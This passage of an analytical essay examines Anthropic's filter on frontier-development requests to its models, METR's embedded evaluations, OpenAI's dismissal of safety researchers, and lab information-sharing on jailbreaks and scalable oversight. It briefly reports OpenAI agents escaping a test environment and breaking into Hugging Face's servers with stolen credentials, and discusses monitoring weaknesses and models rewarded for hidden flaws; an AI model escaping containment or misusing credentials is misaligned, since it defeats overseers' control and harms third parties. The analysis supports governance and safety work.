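A real filter also misses some of the work that goes into building a frontier model. Much of that work is ordinary programming, such as fixing bugs and writing tests, which Anthropic designed the filter to allow. A rival can use Fable 5 for the ordinary programming and give the rest to its own staff.

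### Later models

Anthropic has kept the filter and extended it to at least one cheaper model:

| Model | Filter on frontier development | What happens to a flagged request |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, as launched | Yes, hidden | Fable 5 answers less effectively |
| Fable 5, after the reversal | Yes, visible | Opus 4.8 answers, or the user gets a refusal |
| Opus 5 | No | – |
| Fable 5.1 | Yes, visible | An Opus model answers, or the user gets a refusal |
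| Opus 5.5 | Yes, visible | Opus 5 answers, or the user gets a refusal |
| Fable 5.2 | Not mentioned on the product page | – |

The list of covered tasks has changed a little. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes "a narrow set" that includes distributed training infrastructure, chip design, and kernels for certain non-standard chips. (A kernel is a small program that makes a chip do one kind of calculation efficiently.) Pretraining pipelines are no longer among the examples, though Anthropic doesn't say the list is complete.

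Opus 5.5 has a similar filter, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, but Opus 5 has none. The likely reason is capability, since Opus 5.5 beats Fable 5.1 on several coding tests.

It is harder to tell which safeguards apply to Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* mentions safeguards only for cybersecurity and biology, but that isn't good evidence that the company has dropped the frontier filter. Fable 5.1 has the filter, and its September announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, didn't mention it either.

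Anthropic now bills customers for requests that the filter blocks, to discourage large-scale attempts to get round it. It justifies the charge by saying that this category's false-alarm rate was among its lowest as of September. Still, Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, warns that harmless machine learning work can trigger the filter. The guide explains the category by referring to competing AI models, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict, and doesn't mention acceleration.

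Anthropic has not announced an exemption for vetted AI safety researchers. Its verification programmes cover cybersecurity and the life sciences. A biologist who passes the life sciences verification gets a version of Mythos 5.1 with looser biology safeguards, but all other safeguards stay in place.

### Safety research that looks like frontier development

The lack of an exemption matters because much safety research involves the same tasks as building a model. Suppose a researcher wants to test whether removing every document about nerve agents from a model's training text keeps it from learning about them. She has to build a pretraining pipeline to find out, and her request for help with it could match a rival's word for word.

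The essay on silent safeguards lists three kinds of research close to the boundary: safety work during pretraining, safety work in later training, and the study of models' internal mechanisms. In the day after the launch, its author talked to many friends in safety research. Almost none could tell whether their work would trigger the filter, and they were very hesitant to use Fable 5. These friends are a small group, and they were reacting to the hidden version of the filter. With a visible filter, they can at least test whether their work triggers it.

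Better classifiers would solve only part of the problem. When Fable 5 is switched out because someone asked about the mathematics in a published paper, the classifier has probably misjudged the task, and Anthropic can train it to do better. But the classifier correctly flags the nerve agent researcher's task, because she really is building a pretraining pipeline.

If a million requests included 200 from rivals building frontier models and 100 from safety researchers who need help with the same kinds of system, a perfect classifier would flag all 300, or 0.03% of the traffic. None would count as a false alarm, yet a third would come from safety researchers. Anthropic's low rate of false alarms therefore doesn't show that the filter spares safety work.

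Cybersecurity has the same difficulty, since a defender and an attacker can both ask for an exploit. Anthropic addresses this there by vetting the person. Vetting would work less well here, because the safety team at a rival frontier lab would qualify for any sensible exemption and works alongside the people who train the lab's models.

The filter may do only modest harm to safety research, but it may also do little to slow rivals, because a researcher in either group who gets Opus 4.8 loses only the difference between it and Fable 5. The larger that difference is for this work, the more the filter hinders both groups. Anthropic can change that balance only by filtering tasks that rivals need much more than safety researchers do. Its later emphasis on unusual chips may be an example, since safety researchers probably need to design kernels for them less often than they need to train a model.

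### Howard's proposal

Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic had restricted the wrong people. He proposed that whichever lab has the best model should stop using it for frontier AI work and let all the others use it instead. "By definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance," he wrote (quoted in Willison, 2026), and it would avoid a dangerous imbalance of power. Anthropic had done the opposite by using its best model for frontier research while limiting others.

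Howard himself doesn't want to slow AI down. He would rather let as many people as possible use AI to improve AI. He argued that a lab that has the best model and says it fears acceleration should start any slowdown with its own staff.

This criticism of the filter is hard to answer. While Anthropic leads, a filter that slows only its rivals lets its lead grow but doesn't slow the frontier, because the leader sets the frontier's pace.

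But the frontier could still advance under Howard's rule. The rule only stops the leader from using one model, so the leader can continue its research with older ones. A rival could also advance the frontier by passing the leader.

A rough calculation gives an idea of the size of the effect. Take the earlier leader and follower, six months (7 points on Epoch AI's index) apart and both advancing by 14 points a year. Suppose that the leader's best model makes research 1.5 times as fast, while its older models and the follower's own model make it 1.3 times as fast. These speeds are invented. Under Howard's rule, the two labs swap:

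- The leader slows to 14 × 1.3 ÷ 1.5, or about 12.1 points a year.
- The follower speeds up to 14 × 1.5 ÷ 1.3, or about 16.2 points a year.

The gap closes by about 4 points a year, so the follower catches up after 21 months. By then the frontier has moved about 21 points instead of 24, a delay of roughly three months. The rule then applies to the follower, which loses the use of the best model and slows to 14 points a year, the frontier's original pace. So on these numbers, the rule delays the frontier only once, and the old leader loses its whole lead.

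Howard's claim is closer to true if the leader gives up frontier work entirely. The frontier then stops advancing, but only until the follower closes the 7-point gap, which takes about five months at its new speed.

Rivals do pass Anthropic's models in practice. On 1 September, Anthropic described Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the world's most advanced models for coding and knowledge work. In the comparison it published with Fable 5.2 in November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon both beat Fable 5.1 on two tests of coding and one of scientific research:

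| Test | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 32.4% | 42.8% | 41.1% | 49.1% |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 56.3% | 65.5% | 61.2% | 69.9% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 52.6% | 68.1% | 64.8% | 74.6% |

Anthropic ran its own models with their safeguards on, which may have lowered their scores a little. Still, rivals overtook a leading model within about three months, even though they couldn't use it as freely as Howard's rule would have allowed.

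The rule would also need a way to decide who is in the lead. Fable 5.2 scores highest on all three of these tests, but Gemini 4 Carbon beats it on a test of business workflows. A lab could also keep its best model unreleased, and therefore unranked, and use it freely without breaking the rule, unless the rule covered unreleased models and somebody could inspect them.

### Anthropic's case against stopping alone

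Five days before it released Fable 5, Anthropic wrote in an essay called "When AI builds itself" that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. But the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that Anthropic indicated it would not pause alone, because a slowdown without worldwide coordination would give the "least cautious" developers a chance to catch up.

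By that reasoning, Howard's proposal is worse than an ordinary pause because it also gives the least cautious developers the best available tool. In the example, the follower reaches the frontier 21 months later and determines how fast it advances from then on. If the follower is less careful than the old leader, a three-month delay may not make up for the added risk.

Anthropic and Howard therefore disagree partly about which lab's progress is dangerous. The filter slows careless developers a little and doesn't restrict Anthropic, so people who mainly fear those developers have some reason to like it. But anyone who thinks no lab, including Anthropic, can yet build much more powerful systems safely should prefer limits on the leading lab, because it will build them first.

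Neither the filter nor excluding rivals by name commits Anthropic to using a longer lead for testing, and a company that expects rivals to catch up has a strong incentive to keep developing its AI.

### Concentrated power

Some people would object to the filter however careful Anthropic was. A few people at one company decided which uses of its best model were acceptable, and overnight they added a kind of AI research to a list of restricted subjects that included cyberattacks and bioweapons. The essay on silent safeguards presents this as a preview of a world in which a small group controls powerful AI and decides what everyone else may do with it.

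The essay also accuses Anthropic of protecting its lead. If models like Fable 5 speed up AI development, withholding that help makes it harder for other labs, academics and open-source developers to catch up. Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, told his followers that concentrating these capabilities was "net negative for humanity".

How much the filter holds back those trying to catch up depends on the gap between Fable 5 and its substitutes. If a rival lab loses less than one month of progress in six, the effect on the balance between labs is small, and differences in computing power probably matter much more. The filter may do more harm to a university group or small company that has no strong model of its own, although they can also use Opus 4.8.

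The complaint about who decides doesn't depend on that gap. Making the filter visible partly addressed the complaint, because users can now see when the filter acts and object. But Anthropic still chooses what the filter covers and can widen it without asking anyone.

Critics also doubted Anthropic's motives. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote that the hidden version greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". But Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic had legitimate, if partly competitive, reasons to keep others from building frontier models with its products, and that its serious mistake was to hide what it was doing.

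As Mowshowitz says, a company may refuse to help its competitors, but that right isn't evidence that refusing makes anyone safer. With the filter, Anthropic gives up little that a profit-seeking company would mind losing. A limit on its own research would have been more convincing evidence that it is concerned about acceleration. Anthropic says its staff had already used Mythos 5 extensively in their daily work before the launch, and the filter on Fable 5 didn't restrict that.

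## Sharing with readers who do not build frontier models

Outsiders could not tell from Anthropic's filter how fast the company's own research was going. To find out, they would have to read internal records that a rival would also like to see. In 2026 Anthropic showed many of these records to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and does not train frontier ones.

This approach selects readers by what they can and will do with a finding. Besides evaluators like METR, these readers could include regulators and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. Their staff can understand a training technique but have neither the computing power nor any reason to build a frontier model with it.

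In the earlier example, the world had 100 units of research capacity and a fast follower gained 18 units of uplift from a finding. An evaluator might have 0.05 units, so its own uplift would be negligible even if the finding were completely new to it. However, somebody there could still pass the finding to the follower. Suppose each reader has a 1% chance per year of doing so. With six readers, the chance that at least one does is about 6%, which makes the expected uplift 0.06 × 18, or about 1.1. With 30 readers, the chance is 26% and the expected uplift is 4.7. The expected uplift therefore depends much more on how many people at the evaluator read the finding than on how many chips the evaluator has.

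### What METR saw at Anthropic

In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of the company's tests of this ability had become too easy for the model, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, lists the private material METR received: an internal review of the report, some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs of acceleration, the survey questions, and details of how Anthropic had followed up with respondents. METR also drew on an earlier review, for which it had seen answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages that Anthropic cut from a public report.

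Staff had to judge in the survey whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so people who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would have given the same answer. Anthropic went back only to the five people who at first gave a different answer, which METR thought could bias the results toward low risk. METR also learned from the correspondence about the missing answer, which Anthropic had counted as a negative.

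METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of evidence outside the report. Its own tests had found the model incapable of such work, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a field of science. The private material helped METR find weaknesses in Anthropic's argument, but METR did not think this material was enough to establish the conclusion.

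Under the two organisations' confidentiality agreement, Anthropic could redact sensitive information from the review or veto it, but it did neither. A badly worded survey question wouldn't help anyone train a model, so concern about acceleration gave Anthropic little reason to cut anything.

In October, METR published a second review, covering the section on misalignment in Anthropic's August report. Misalignment is the danger that a model pursues aims its developer never intended. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was still that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities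 were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

Someone who had read only the public version would have been too confident in the monitoring. Jurkovic and colleagues corrected that impression without publishing the examples. As before, Anthropic had a veto and the right to redact, and made no redactions.

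METR had much deeper access for the work on acceleration it published in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

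In METR's main measurement, based on an index of test scores, the pace rose to 1.9 times the old rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, and if the causes add up, AI contributed 0.72 of the extra 0.9 and would alone have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate.

In this assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had reserved the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep private.

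Even so, the public learned something that Anthropic's own report had obscured. The public version put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

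Anthropic expected serious trouble to begin at roughly a doubling, so it matters how far below that level the company was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

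| Published | Subject | What METR saw | What Anthropic redacted | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Automated research, February report | Supplement, survey questions, correspondence | Nothing | Risk very low, but the report doesn't establish it |
| October | Misalignment, August report | Internal version of the report | Nothing | Risk probably low, mainly because the models' abilities are limited |
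| November | Speed of Anthropic's research | Private report, internal data, interviews | Most of the most informative evidence | Progress about twice as fast, warning threshold plausibly crossed |

Anthropic redacted heavily only when the evidence concerned how and how fast it builds models. An evaluator who has seen the original text is one of the few outsiders who could say whether safety or only commercial advantage justified a redaction. But in its May review, METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave its non-public evidence out of the report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, acknowledged that METR had set a high bar for contesting redactions and had left out some unflattering claims.

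### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access comparable to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work with this access. Anthropic wanted to be publicly accountable but said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as information about computing power and training, was commercially sensitive.

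Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic kept the authority to require some redactions.

The argument for embedding evaluators in a company is that reviewers who receive a finished report can check only what the company chose to include. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions behind it, talk to staff and find blind spots. This should be especially useful for measuring acceleration, because the evidence is spread across many teams. But embedded evaluators will also learn a lot about training that they don't need to know, so a leak would do more damage.

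Under Anthropic's criteria for independence, evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Its arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is hard to judge by these criteria because both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Anthropic admits that there is no settled way to fund the work and no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

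According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research, a London-based evaluator, generally asks the companies it works for to pay a fair market price. It refuses payment that depends on the outcome, takes no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off evaluations of that company. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the acceleration assessment, only free use of Anthropic's models. Working unpaid removes the incentive to please a client in the hope of another contract, but the evaluator still depends on the company for future access.

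Apollo also grades how openly it shares each piece of work. Every new project starts at the most restricted level, and anyone who wants to share it more widely has to justify doing so. For the cheaper training technique, this default is safer than Navaie's proposal, because Navaie's committee would have no safety grounds for restricting the technique. Apollo would keep it private until someone made the case for sharing it. Harmless results also start out private, which will sometimes delay useful work.

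Apollo limits sensitive information to as few people as is practical, a common security rule called least privilege. By the arithmetic above, reducing the number of readers from 30 to six removes more than three quarters of the follower's expected uplift.

### Confidential reports to a government office

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, created a legal channel for sharing some of this information with the state. Its strictest rules apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Every three months, unless they arrange another schedule, these companies must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The office accepts the summaries confidentially, and the state's public records law does not require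 it to release them.

A lab's AI speeds up the lab's own research through internal use, so the law covers the right activity. But its definition of catastrophic risk fits the acceleration hazard less well, because it requires a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example because a model helped someone make a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control. A doubling in the speed of a lab's research is not such an incident. A company could reasonably include it as a contributing cause, but could also leave it out.

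The office also receives only a summary of the evidence. Private details changed METR's view in October, and a summary may omit such details. The office is better known for handling wildfires and earthquakes, so it will need specialists to notice what is missing.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI send fuller reports on their most capable models to the European AI Office, whose officials are legally required to protect trade secrets. METR gives that office technical assistance, so the same small group of experts advises both a regulator and the companies it regulates.

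### A test based on role

Courts faced a similar problem long before AI. A company in a lawsuit may need to see a competitor's secrets to argue its case, but its executives could use those secrets to win customers. Judges often let the company's lawyers read the documents on condition that nobody else at the company does.

In *U.S. Steel v. United States* (1984), a case about steel imports, a trade court refused to let U.S. Steel's staff lawyers see confidential information that other companies had submitted, because the lawyers were employees. The appeals court held that employment alone was not a good enough reason, since an outside lawyer may be just as close to a client's business, for instance by sitting on its board. It said judges should instead ask whether the particular lawyer takes part in "competitive decisionmaking", which means advising on matters such as pricing or product design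 in light of similar information about a competitor.

The test applies even if the lawyer is honest. In *FTC v. Exxon* (1980), another appeals court had pointed out that people find it hard to put what they have learned out of their minds, however good their intentions. For limiting acceleration, the test is a better model than a background check because the readers who pose that risk are honest too.

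For an AI finding, the equivalent of a competitive decision is a decision about how to train a frontier model. A discoverer applying the test to the cheaper training technique would ask whether each reader makes such decisions or advises the people who do:

- A METR employee who measures a lab's pace of progress passes.
- A professor who spends one day a week consulting for a lab's training team fails, although her university would satisfy any check of legitimacy.
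- A lawyer at Google who works only on office leases passes, though she has no need to see the technique.
- An engineer on a frontier lab's safety team fails if he helps design its training rewards, however much he cares about safety.

As the lease lawyer shows, passing the test isn't enough reason to share. In *U.S. Steel*, the appeals court also considered how badly the company needed its own lawyers in a complicated case that was already far advanced.

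The test also helps Anthropic choose evaluators if it is applied to people instead of organisations. Anthropic has been in early discussions with Hugging Face, which hosts other people's AI models, trains small models of its own and publishes detailed accounts of how it trained them. A Hugging Face employee who tests models for dangerous abilities could pass, but a colleague who writes those accounts should not see a new training method.

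Merging companies use a related arrangement called a clean team. Suppose two airlines want to know how much they would save by combining their routes. They are still competitors until the merger closes, so exchanging fares could break antitrust law. Instead, they give the figures to a small group of outside consultants and employees who have no part in setting prices. The group studies both companies' data and tells the executives only the total saving.

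METR's work on acceleration resembled this. It read the raw evidence and gave the public the figure "about twice as fast", with little of the explanation. Rival labs can learn even from that figure that such a speed-up is possible, which is a small idea hazard, but they would learn much more from the redacted pages.

Courts and companies also restrict what people do after seeing confidential information. Under *In re Deutsche Bank* (2010), a lawyer who has seen a competitor's technical secrets may have to avoid drafting patents in the same field, often for a year or two. Members of a clean team may similarly have to avoid pricing jobs if the merger falls through. An evaluator could promise not to do training work at a lab for a year, but METR is based in California, where courts might refuse to enforce the promise, as they do most noncompete agreements.

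Lawyers who misuse a secret have more to lose than evaluators do. A judge can punish them, and the bar can end their careers. If an evaluator breaks a confidentiality agreement, the lab can sue, but the leak would be as hard to prove as one by a former employee.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

A test based on people's roles determines who may receive information, but not what a lab's own staff may tell them. OpenAI's dispute with three of its safety researchers seems to have been about the latter.

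In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that on 8 October the three published an open letter denying that they had mishandled sensitive information.

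OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI gave no further details.

Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody explained what he had done wrong. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before he shared them. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

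These accounts conflict less than they appear to. A researcher could have permission to talk to METR and still tell it something that company policy forbade, and OpenAI could enforce a real policy more harshly against people it found troublesome. Without seeing the messages, outsiders can't tell whether either happened.

The dispute can still reduce what evaluators learn. The three researchers wrote that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. An employee who doesn't know what they're allowed to share will tell METR less, and METR may not notice that anything is missing. A written list of what staff may share, with a named person to settle doubtful cases, would protect both the lab's secrets and the people who talk to evaluators.

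SB 53 would probably not have helped them. It protects certain safety employees who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to act. It does not cover reports to a nonprofit evaluator, even one the company invited in.

### Dependence, careers and governments in a hurry

The critic S. E. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR can't hold Anthropic to account because it has too few staff, too many ties to the company and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. The comparison with banking is generous, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff, ties that might require an accountant to give up an audit.

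METR's reviews are some evidence against the harsher version of this criticism. METR said publicly that one Anthropic report didn't support its own conclusion and that another was far from adequate, even though Anthropic could veto both reviews. METR also raised commitments of about $71 million from other sources in the six months to August. But donations can't replace access to Anthropic's internal data, and outsiders can't count the criticisms an evaluator softened to keep that access.

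The shared building also makes secrecy harder. A METR employee who knows how Anthropic trains its models may have lunch with someone who trains models for a competitor, and either could leak information unintentionally. Evaluators are also targets for theft. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to publicly available models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

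Evaluators and officials also take jobs at labs. In July 2025, Korbak was at Britain's AI Security Institute and Balesni was at Apollo when they led a paper on monitoring the reasoning of AI models. A little over a year later, both had joined OpenAI, which was dismissing them. Such moves can bring useful expertise into a lab, but a reader who doesn't build frontier models today may be building them next year, and she will bring what she has read with her.

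Another problem with sharing findings with governments is that many of them want AI to develop faster. The United States called its July 2025 action plan for AI "Winning the Race", and the European Union is helping to pay for very large AI data centres. An official who learned of the cheaper training technique might feel she had a duty to tell her country's leading lab. The discoverer could apply the role test inside the government and share only with officials who assess risks and take no part in industrial policy, but those officials' superiors may be able to overrule them.

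Governments do have one good use for the technique. SB 53 identifies frontier developers partly by the number of computing operations they use to train a model. If the technique halves the computing needed, a company could build an equally capable model with 5 × 10^25 operations, half the legal threshold, and escape the law. A regulator who knew the size of the saving could ask legislators to lower the threshold without knowing how to achieve it.

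Safety findings are harder to use without building frontier models. METR can find faults in systems that a lab already runs. In early 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, which the company could repair. But the tool that traces training rewards is useless to METR unless a lab lets METR run it on the lab's training records.

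If a lab agreed, METR could keep the tool and report only which rewards had leaked, much as a security product built on Mythos 5 may deliver only a patch. The lab would fix those leaks without learning how to find others, though the fixes might still make its model somewhat more capable. The lab would also have to let outsiders run software it couldn't inspect on some of its most valuable data, which few labs are likely to accept.

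## Sharing between rival labs under agreed limits

If a lab won't let METR run the reward-tracing tool on its training records, the lab has to run the tool itself. The discoverer then has to give the tool to the companies whose progress worries her. Rival labs already exchange some safety information, so she can see what they have found easy to share.

### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit through which large AI companies work together on safety. Its director, Meserole (2026), named six members in testimony in June: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI and the Chinese labs were not among them.

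In March 2025, all the members signed an agreement to share information about threats to public safety and national security. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three subjects:

- **Vulnerabilities:** ways to defeat a model's safeguards, such as poisoned training data or jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules).
- **Threats:** who is trying to break into or manipulate frontier models, and how.
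- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously.

Information shared through the Frontier Model Forum goes only to its members. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had exchanged details of security flaws, collections of jailbreaks, and improved safety protocols through a system designed to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. The Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier companies next.

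Rival labs are the right recipients for findings about misuse hazards like these. If Anthropic finds a jailbreak that makes Claude explain how to produce a nerve agent, a variant may well work on OpenAI's and Google's models, which only those companies can fix. Their staff don't want to make nerve agents, and knowing the jailbreak doesn't help them train a more capable model. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other firms.

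The agreement is voluntary, and its full text isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how much a member may keep to itself. *On closed-door AI safety research* notes that the public description covers dangerous autonomy but apparently not the techniques for controlling it. The later update includes safety protocols, which suggests that members do share some remedies, but none of the three subjects clearly includes a training method. A lab could report under the first subject that its rewards had leaked, but it would have no obvious reason to share the tool it used to find the leak.

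Labs also withhold safety research for their own reasons. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites a Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Anthropic researchers told the essay's author that they were largely free to publish, but that writing a paper takes effort and the company weighs the risks. A lab may also withhold research because it wants to be known as the only safe one. According to the essay, this secrecy could help slow AI down, because a lab that has to repeat its rivals' safety work has fewer people left to build more powerful models. The drawback is that the lab's models are less safe until it catches up.

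### Scalable oversight

Labs train models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate answers and the lab rewards the model for the ones they prefer. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad. If a model writes 10,000 lines of code, a rater may approve a program with a hidden flaw, and the training then rewards the model for flaws that people don't notice.

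Scalable oversight means supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily check. One method is to train a second model, a critic, to point out errors. The rater then only has to judge whether each criticism is right.

Suppose raters catch 40% of serious errors by themselves and 80% with a critic. The share they miss falls from 60% to 20%, which makes the model safer to rely on. The same improvement in telling good work from bad also lets the lab reward good programming much more accurately, so the model becomes a better programmer.

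RLHF is a precedent for safety research that also speeds up capabilities. Researchers intended it to make models behave as people want, but it also made chatbots useful enough to sell, and the profits paid for more capability research. People still disagree about whether it was good for safety overall.

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* argues that governments should publish their methods for keeping AI under control, because such methods don't help anyone train bigger models. It concedes that this varies by method, since tests and monitoring systems add little capability while RLHF adds a lot. For mixed cases, it suggests removing the details most useful for capability, and accepting a small boost to capability where that is impossible.

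The critic shows how far this can go:

| What the lab shares | What a rival can do for safety | What a rival can do for capability |
|---|---|---|
| A list of errors the critic tends to miss | Check for the same blind spots | Little |
| Programs with planted errors | Measure how well its own oversight works | Some, since it can train its own critic to pass the test |
| Limited use of the critic on the lab's servers | Audit a finished model | Little, if the limit is low enough |
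| The method for training the critic | Build its own critic | Use that critic to train better models |

The limit in the third row matters because a critic's verdicts can serve as training rewards, as Claude's grades did for DeepSeek. With 1,000 checks, a rival could estimate its model's error rate fairly closely. If the model made serious errors in 20% of programs and the critic were accurate, the audit would usually give a figure between 17.5% and 22.5%. But 1,000 verdicts are probably too few to train a frontier model on; DeepSeek's operation involved more than 150,000 exchanges.

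Separation isn't possible for the last row. Anyone who can build the critic can also use it to supply rewards, and that next step is too obvious for redaction to hide.

### Sharing results without methods

A lab could instead tell its rivals what it found but not how it found it. The findings alone can still save a rival months of work. Suppose only one of ten plausible ways to train a critic works, and each takes a month to test. A rival that tries them in random order needs 5.5 months on average. If it learns that three particular methods failed, it needs four. If it learns which one works, it needs one. Learning only that one of the ten works saves no testing, but might persuade a rival to start looking.

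Some failures are much better to share than others. If a training method makes a lab's model worse at programming, the lab will soon notice, so a warning only saves it time. But the lab may never notice that a method has taught the model to hide its mistakes. Warning a rival about that failure could prevent a disaster while giving the rival little help with capability.

### A trusted intermediary

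The discoverer often can't judge these cases herself, because she doesn't know what each lab already has. An intermediary with access to several labs could find out. If two labs had independently built similar critics, the intermediary could let them compare notes with almost no uplift to either, and send a third lab only the planted errors. (The third lab might guess why it got less, and that guess would itself be a small idea hazard.)

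*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* proposes an independent public authority to decide what counts as an improvement in safety. OpenAI, by contrast, said in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body is modeled on FINRA, through which American brokers regulate themselves. FINRA answers to a government agency, but The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to launch their body without government oversight, by early 2027 if all goes well.

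Such a body could take on decisions about sharing research, but its three founders would have a stake in every decision and might all approve an exchange that sped them all up. To limit acceleration, an intermediary would need the power to refuse an exchange that every lab involved wanted.

### Choosing labs by their safety record

A discoverer could also give her finding only to labs that have been careful in the past. Judging them by their known accidents would mislead her, because a lab that investigated less and admitted nothing would appear to have had fewer. For example, the public knows that Anthropic ran contractor chats without its bioweapon filters, and that its models' reasoning leaked into their rewards, because Anthropic disclosed both.

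Better questions are how quickly a lab reports its failures, whether it keeps its commitments when they become expensive, and what outside evaluators find when they are given access. Even then, the record describes the lab's past models. METR's low estimate of the risk from Anthropic's models rested mainly on the models' limited abilities, so it is weak evidence of how safely Anthropic would handle a more capable model produced by a better training technique.

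A specific promise would be more useful than a good reputation. The lab could agree to use the critic to audit finished models and never to supply rewards. Evaluators inside the lab could check this, since the rewards appear in the training records. A lab given a cheaper training technique might promise to spend the savings on safety experiments, but this would be harder to verify because money saved on one project frees money for the others.

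A careful lab that makes no such promise may still advance the frontier. Suppose it leads by six months and the finding saves it three months of work. If it spends all three on extra testing, it releases its next model on the original date, and the model is probably safer. If it spends only one month on testing, it releases the model two months early.

The lab's rivals will also react. A follower that sees the leader pulling away may give up, or it may skip its own tests to keep up. If the careful lab is the follower, helping it catch up may make a careless leader hurry. Two formal models help explain when knowing a rival's position, or getting help from a rival, makes a race more dangerous.

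### Racing to the precipice

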